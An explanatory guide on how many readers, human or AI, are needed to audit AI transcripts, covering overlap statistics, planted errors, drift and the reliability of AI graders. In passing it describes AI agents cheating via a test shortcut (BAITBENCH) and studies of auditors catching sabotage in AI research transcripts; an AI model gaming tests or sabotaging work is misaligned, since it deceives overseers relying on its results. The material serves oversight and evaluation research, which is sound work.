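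False alarms add up too. If three readers each wrongly flag 7% of acceptable transcripts, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they wrongly flag about 20%.

| Readers | Failures found if misses are unrelated | Failures found if half are invisible | Acceptable transcripts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 7% |
| 2 | 44% | 38% | 14% |
| 3 | 58% | 44% | 20% |
| 5 | 76% | 48% | 30% |
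| 10 | 94% | 50% | 52% |

False alarms matter most when failures are rare. If 40 of 1,000 transcripts contain a failure, three readers who miss failures independently of one another will find about 23 of them and also flag about 188 acceptable transcripts. Somebody then has to pick out the 23 real failures from the 211 flagged transcripts. That is much less work than rereading all 1,000, but a checker who recognises only 70% of real failures will find only about 16 of the 23.

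Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that pooling several reviews caught about twice as many planted faults as a single review, provided someone could pick out the correct findings (*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*).

### Estimating what everyone missed

The overlap between two graders gives a rough estimate of how many failures both missed. Of the two graders who read the same 200 transcripts, the first flagged 8 and the second flagged 10, including 4 that the first had also flagged. If every flag was correct, the second grader found 4 of the first grader's 8 failures, which suggests that the second grader finds about half of all failures. The second grader's 10 would then be about half of the total, so there would be about 20 failures altogether. The graders found 14 between them, which leaves about 6 among the 186 transcripts that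 neither flagged.

With n₁ and n₂ for the number each reader found and m for the number both found, the estimate is:

total failures ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Ecologists use this calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. It assumes that a reader is equally likely to find a failure whether or not the other reader found it, which is wrong if some failures are much harder to see than others. Suppose there are 100 failures and half are invisible to both readers. If each reader finds 25 of the other 50, and on average 12.5 of these are the same, the formula gives a total of 50, which leaves out all the invisible failures.

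The estimate can also be too high if readers specialise in different kinds of failure and so overlap less, or if false alarms raised by only one reader inflate n₁ or n₂ without adding to m. A team should therefore check the flags before using the formula. If its readers have similar backgrounds, it should treat the result as a minimum.

With three readers, a team can also count the failures that only one reader found. If each reader independently finds 25% of 100 failures, they will find about 58 in total, 42 of them found by only one reader, and a fourth reader would add about 11 more. If half the failures are invisible to all the readers and each still finds 25, they will find about 44 in total, only 19 of them found by one reader, and a fourth would add about 3. So when most of the failures found were found by only one reader, another reader of the same kind is probably worth adding. When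 most were found by two or three readers, either few failures remain or these readers can't see the rest. A reader with a different background would help to find out which.

### More readers or more transcripts?

Every repeat reading uses time that could go to a new transcript. Suppose a team has time for 3,000 readings, 4% of transcripts contain a failure, and each reader finds 25% of failures. If the team reads 3,000 different transcripts once, it will find about 30 failures. If it reads 1,000 transcripts three times, it will find about 23. A team that just wants to collect examples will therefore do better reading new transcripts. Repeat reading is for teams that need to know how much their readers miss, or what a particular set contains, such as the transcripts from an incident.

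Teams that use human ratings to compare AI models face a similar choice. With a fixed budget, they can pay for more items or for more raters on each item. Researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology studied this choice in *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025). Teams usually collect three to five ratings per item and keep only the most common answer.

The researchers built a simulator from five real datasets covering toxic comments, chatbot safety and offensiveness across cultures. It generated ratings for two AI models, one of which they had made worse by a known amount. They then tested thousands of ways of dividing a budget to see which ones reliably revealed the difference. In their follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) recall that 1,000 total ratings or fewer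 had been enough to capture the range of people's responses, as long as each item had more than ten raters.

Many raters are needed because a majority label hides how divided people were. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* gives an example of two items that are both labelled "toxic", although raters favour that label much more clearly for one than for the other. If 60% of people would call one chatbot reply unsafe and 90% would call another unsafe, three raters will all say "unsafe" 22% of the time for the first reply and 73% of the time for the second, so a unanimous result leaves a lot of doubt about which kind of reply it is. For the first reply, the standard error of the estimated share of people who would call it unsafe is 28 percentage points with three raters, 15 with ten and 11 with twenty.

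According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*, a team that only wants to know how often a model matches the majority answer should use many items with a few raters each. Extra raters seldom change the majority. Measures that compare the full spread of answers need more raters on fewer items, and they also needed the smallest total budget. The 2024 paper *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* found that giving each item as many as 100 ratings can make a comparison more reproducible than spreading the same budget over more items.

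The follow-up corrected a weakness in the earlier simulations, which treated each item's ratings as independent of other items' ratings. In practice, one person rates many items and brings the same habits to all of them. In a dataset where the same people rated batches of 20 social media comments, accounting for this raised the minimum total number of ratings needed to identify the worse model from 500 to 2,500. These figures are for the measure based on majority answers, and using one rater per comment still worked best.

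But that split doesn't suit every dataset. In another dataset, 123 people had each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations for safety. There, the same measure needed 5,000 ratings, and the best split was 40 raters per conversation. People may have disagreed more about those conversations. In both cases the researchers had randomly changed 30% of the worse model's responses, so a team comparing two models of more similar quality would need more ratings.

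*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each document once gave more stable rankings of AI systems than rating half as many documents twice. This seems to be evidence against repeated review, but the paper compared one rating with two, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from ten or more.

The right number of readers therefore depends on why they might disagree. The chatbot in the jacket conversation either contradicted its own sum or didn't, so two or three careful readers and someone to check their findings should be enough. Whether a chatbot must tell a distressed user that it is an AI is partly a question of values, so a team that wants to know how opinion divides would need dozens of people. None of these studies measured the failures that readers missed, and forty hurried readers could all overlook the same contradiction.

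### Blind reading and planted errors

Readers in an audit should first read each transcript alone, without knowing who else has it or what anyone concluded about it. A team that can't have every transcript read twice can choose some at random for a second reading. Readers shouldn't choose them, because they would probably pick the ones they found difficult, and agreement on those would be lower than on the rest.

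Even a small set of transcripts reviewed by more than one grader can show which verdicts are reliable enough to use. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026), two annotators independently judged whether an intervention inside an AI model had restored a correct answer. They agreed on 84% of yes-or-no verdicts, with a kappa of 0.68, but kappa was only 0.54 on a five-level scale. A team with those results could reasonably report the yes-or-no verdict and treat the finer scale with more caution.

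Planted errors test whether readers notice a problem that the team knows is there, which agreement can't test. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) combined planted errors with blind reading to test an AI grader of teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience watched 12 videos and scored each one on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They saw the AI grader's 120 scores and its reasons only after giving their own scores. They then recorded how far they agreed with each AI score and could revise their own.

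Dong and colleagues told the experts that the AI grader could be wrong and that they should verify its scores instead of copying them. They didn't tell the experts that they had deliberately changed 34 of the scores by at least two points. A later screening kept only the 26 planted errors that a viewer could verify from the video alone. Nine of these scores were too generous and 17 were too harsh.

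The experts' agreement ratings separated the planted errors from correct scores with an AUC of 0.77. Given a random planted error and a random correct score, the experts would have agreed less with the error about 77% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. So they did scrutinize the AI grader's scores to some extent, but they often found a wrong score at least as convincing as a right one. The screening had removed unclear cases, which probably made the test easier than spotting a subtle failure.

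An audit of transcripts could copy much of this design. The team would insert failures into ordinary transcripts, make sure nothing else revealed the changes, and have someone outside the audit confirm that each inserted failure is real, since nearly a quarter of the changes in *EduPanel* were unusable. The team should also insert failures less often than Dong and colleagues, who altered more than a quarter of the scores, because frequent failures can shift readers' thresholds.

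The team can also use planted failures to correct the final count. If three readers find 44% of the planted failures and 20 natural ones, the transcripts probably contain about 45 natural failures. This works only if planted and natural failures are equally hard to find, so the team should model its planted failures on natural ones that earlier readers missed.

### Checking for drift

Readers' standards can change during a long audit as they get tired, learn the task or become used to what they see. In the second VERA-MH study, Bentley and colleagues calculated cumulative agreement after every 30 conversations and found only a slight fall. Alpha was 0.81 after 30 conversations and 0.78 after 60, but the second figure includes the first 30 conversations. If alphas combine roughly like averages, agreement was about 0.75 in the second batch alone and about the same in the third. Calculating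 agreement separately for each batch would help a team catch drift earlier.

Even then, the fall might have come from the chatbots rather than the clinicians, because each batch came from a different chatbot and the clinicians were most consistent when rating GPT-4o. The passage of time or chance could also explain the change between batches. Mixing the three chatbots' conversations within every batch would have separated the effect of the chatbot from the effect of time.

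Agreement also can't reveal a change that all the readers share. If they all gradually become more tolerant of flattery, they will miss more of it but still agree with one another. The team could detect this by spreading planted failures evenly through the audit and comparing how many the readers found early and late, but the comparison needs many planted failures. With 25 in each quarter of the audit and a reader who finds about half, the difference between two quarters has a standard error of 14 percentage points, so only a large change would stand out.

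AI graders don't get tired, but their standards can change suddenly if a company updates the model or somebody rewords the prompt. Dong and colleagues used a single fixed version of their model. When a team has to change versions, it can test the new one on transcripts that already have reference labels before using it to grade new ones.

### Reasons and adjudication

Readers should record the passage that prompted each flag and say briefly what is wrong. The person checking the flags can then go straight to the two contradictory replies in the jacket conversation.

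It also prevents false agreement. One reader might flag the jacket conversation because the chatbot abandoned a correct sum, and another because it never asked which price the shopkeeper meant. A table of verdicts would count these as the same failure found twice. The team should count them as separate findings in the overlap formula, because otherwise m will be too large and the estimate of remaining failures too small.

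The adjudicator, who settles the disputes, will expect to find failures if they see only flagged transcripts. Mixing in some that nobody flagged, without marking which is which, makes it harder to approve flags by default. It might also uncover a few missed failures, although a small sample won't give a good estimate of how many there are. In the example with 1,000 transcripts, about 17 failures remain among the 789 that no reader flagged. A random sample of 100 of those would contain about two failures on average, and about one sample in ten would contain none.

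The team should keep everyone's original verdicts after the adjudicator has decided. In *EduPanel*, a researcher set the reference scores after reviewing the experts' blind scores, their discussion and the AI grader's comments. Dong and colleagues compared the AI grader's scores with this reference and with the average of the experts' blind scores, which they calculated after dropping the highest and lowest score for each item. The average difference was 0.55 points from the reference and 0.85 from the blind scores. The researcher may have corrected some of the experts' mistakes, or the AI grader's comments may have influenced the researcher to set scores closer to the AI's. Dong and colleagues treat the comparison with the blind scores as the main one, which they could make only because they had kept those scores.

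The same doubt applies to the reported benefit of showing experts the AI grader's work. On the 86 scores that had been left unaltered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 points to 0.73 after they saw the AI grader's scores and reasons. But if the AI grader's comments influenced both the experts and the reference, the two would have moved closer together even if the comments were wrong.

*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) used a professional annotation team on a fixed fee, with a public commitment not to adjust any label to improve its agreement with an AI model. The labels from all seven human and AI raters are public, so anyone can check the disagreements.

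### AI models as second graders

Human readers are expensive, and AI models could serve as the extra readers instead, but the early results from VERA-MH were discouraging. Belli and colleagues found that their first AI grader chose "best practice" in 88% of its ratings, while clinicians chose it in 46% of theirs, so the two must have disagreed on at least roughly 42% of ratings. The AI grader also never used the label "actively damaging", which clinicians chose 7% of the time, so it would have found no serious failures as a second reader.

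Later graders did much better, with a new rubric and newer models. The table compares four of them with the verdict that most clinicians gave. The last column gives figures only for the graders that found the smallest and largest shares of the serious failures.

| AI grader | Krippendorff's alpha with clinicians | Share of "high potential for harm" ratings found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.82 | 77.4% (lowest) |
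| GPT-4o | 0.81 | In between |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.78 | 84.9% (highest) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.77 | In between |

The grader that agreed most with the clinicians found the smallest share of the serious failures. The differences in alpha are well within the margin of error, so this may be chance. It is still a reason to choose a second reader by the share of serious failures it finds rather than by its overall agreement. Even the best of the four missed about 15% of the ratings that clinicians considered potentially very harmful.

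An AI grader can also be balanced overall but lean one way on particular questions. GPT-4o was harsher than the clinicians' consensus on 6.6% of ratings and more lenient on another 6.6%. But it leaned harsh on whether the chatbot guided the user to human care (13.3% harsher, 5.3% more lenient) and lenient on whether the chatbot respected the limits of an AI system (11.8% harsher, 15.8% more lenient). Adjusting its overall strictness would not fix either lean.

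Running the same model again will find little that the first run missed, so it is a poor substitute for adding a different grader. When Bentley and colleagues ran each of four models five times, each model's verdicts agreed across runs at an alpha of between 0.92 and 0.98, compared with 0.78 between models. They suggest pooling verdicts from several models and not using a model as the only grader of its own conversations.

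How a team combines people and AI models matters as much as which model it picks. Suppose an AI grader finds 80% of failures, a person finds 70%, and their misses are unrelated. If the person reads only what the AI grader flagged, the two will find 56%, which is fewer than the person would find by reading everything. If both read everything and the team follows up all flags, they'll find 94%. A team that can't have people read everything could have them read the flagged transcripts and a random sample of the rest, to get some idea of what the AI grader misses.

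### When AI graders agree with each other

High agreement between AI graders may partly reflect how clear the evidence is. In *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026), AI agents built prediction models from data that contained an optional shortcut. Using the shortcut raised an agent's score on a public test but not on hidden data. Two AI graders, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, read a record of each run and decided whether the agent had cheated. They agreed on 93.6% of runs, with a kappa of 0.872. The researchers also checked the graders against human annotations.

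The graders had unusually good evidence, of a kind that ordinary chatbot conversations don't provide. The record included the agent's score on the hidden data, so both graders could see any large gap between the two scores, which is a strong sign of cheating.

Agreement was much lower on one of the three tasks. The labels in that task were random, so an honest agent should have reported that there was nothing to predict. Agents often looked at the answers anyway, but under the graders' instructions this alone did not count as cheating if the final solution did not use them. One grader flagged 11.7% of these runs and the other 21.0%, with a kappa of 0.52. These figures imply that they agreed on about 87% of the runs. They also imply that the stricter grader flagged roughly five in six of the runs flagged by the more lenient one, so most of the disagreement looks like a difference in threshold.

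A third AI grader, GLM-5.2, came from a company with no models among the agents. It agreed with GPT-5.4 on 96.4% of runs and with Claude on 93.5%. Prasad and colleagues also found no reliable sign that Claude or GPT-5.4 graded agents from its own company more leniently. These results make favouritism a less likely explanation for the verdicts, but all three graders could still make the same mistake for other reasons.

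In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, two human raters and five AI models labelled the same 90 items from the abstracts of scientific papers. Every pair of AI models agreed with each other more than either human rater agreed with any model. The two human raters, one a non-expert and the other a professional team, had a kappa of only 0.17 with each other, so their labels were not reliable enough to check the models against. The models could have agreed because they were skilled or because they misread the abstracts in the same way.

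AI graders can also differ consistently in how severely they judge. Apollo Research (2026) inserted failures such as exposed passwords and unwanted deletions into records of AI coding sessions, and had AI models score 2,904 records for severity. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to give more severe scores, and Claude Sonnet and Opus more cautious ones. If a team sends every record above a certain score to a person, switching graders could change how many reviewers it needs, even if the agents' behavior stays the same. The team should therefore use planted failures to set a separate cut-off for each AI grader.

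### Checking the AI graders

In *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026), Anthropic argues that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Its advice includes checking AI graders against human experts and reporting statistical uncertainty, according to Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. Business Standard reports that Anthropic warns that AI graders can overlook harmful information, favour long answers or prefer models from their own company. They may also pass a harmful answer because it comes with a warning.

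A team can test its grader for these faults. To find out whether warnings sway the grader, the team could take 50 harmful answers, add a warning to a copy of each, and compare the verdicts. It could test the effect of length the same way, by padding answers without changing what they say. In the jacket conversation, it could follow the chatbot's bad advice with a friendly reminder to check prices carefully. The advice would be just as wrong, so a grader that changed its verdict from fail to pass would be responding to the reminder.

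Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for researchers applying for its grants, gives similar advice in more detail. Anthropic asks them to calibrate graders against expert labels, publish the agreement, consider using a grader model other than the ones being tested, and read a sample of transcripts by hand. The document lists models grading themselves or related models as a common problem.

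The sample that people read should include transcripts on which the AI graders agree. When two graders make the same mistake, they agree, so people who read only the disagreements will miss it. Reading only the disagreements would still save time, since in *BAITBENCH* it would have meant reading about 6% of the runs.
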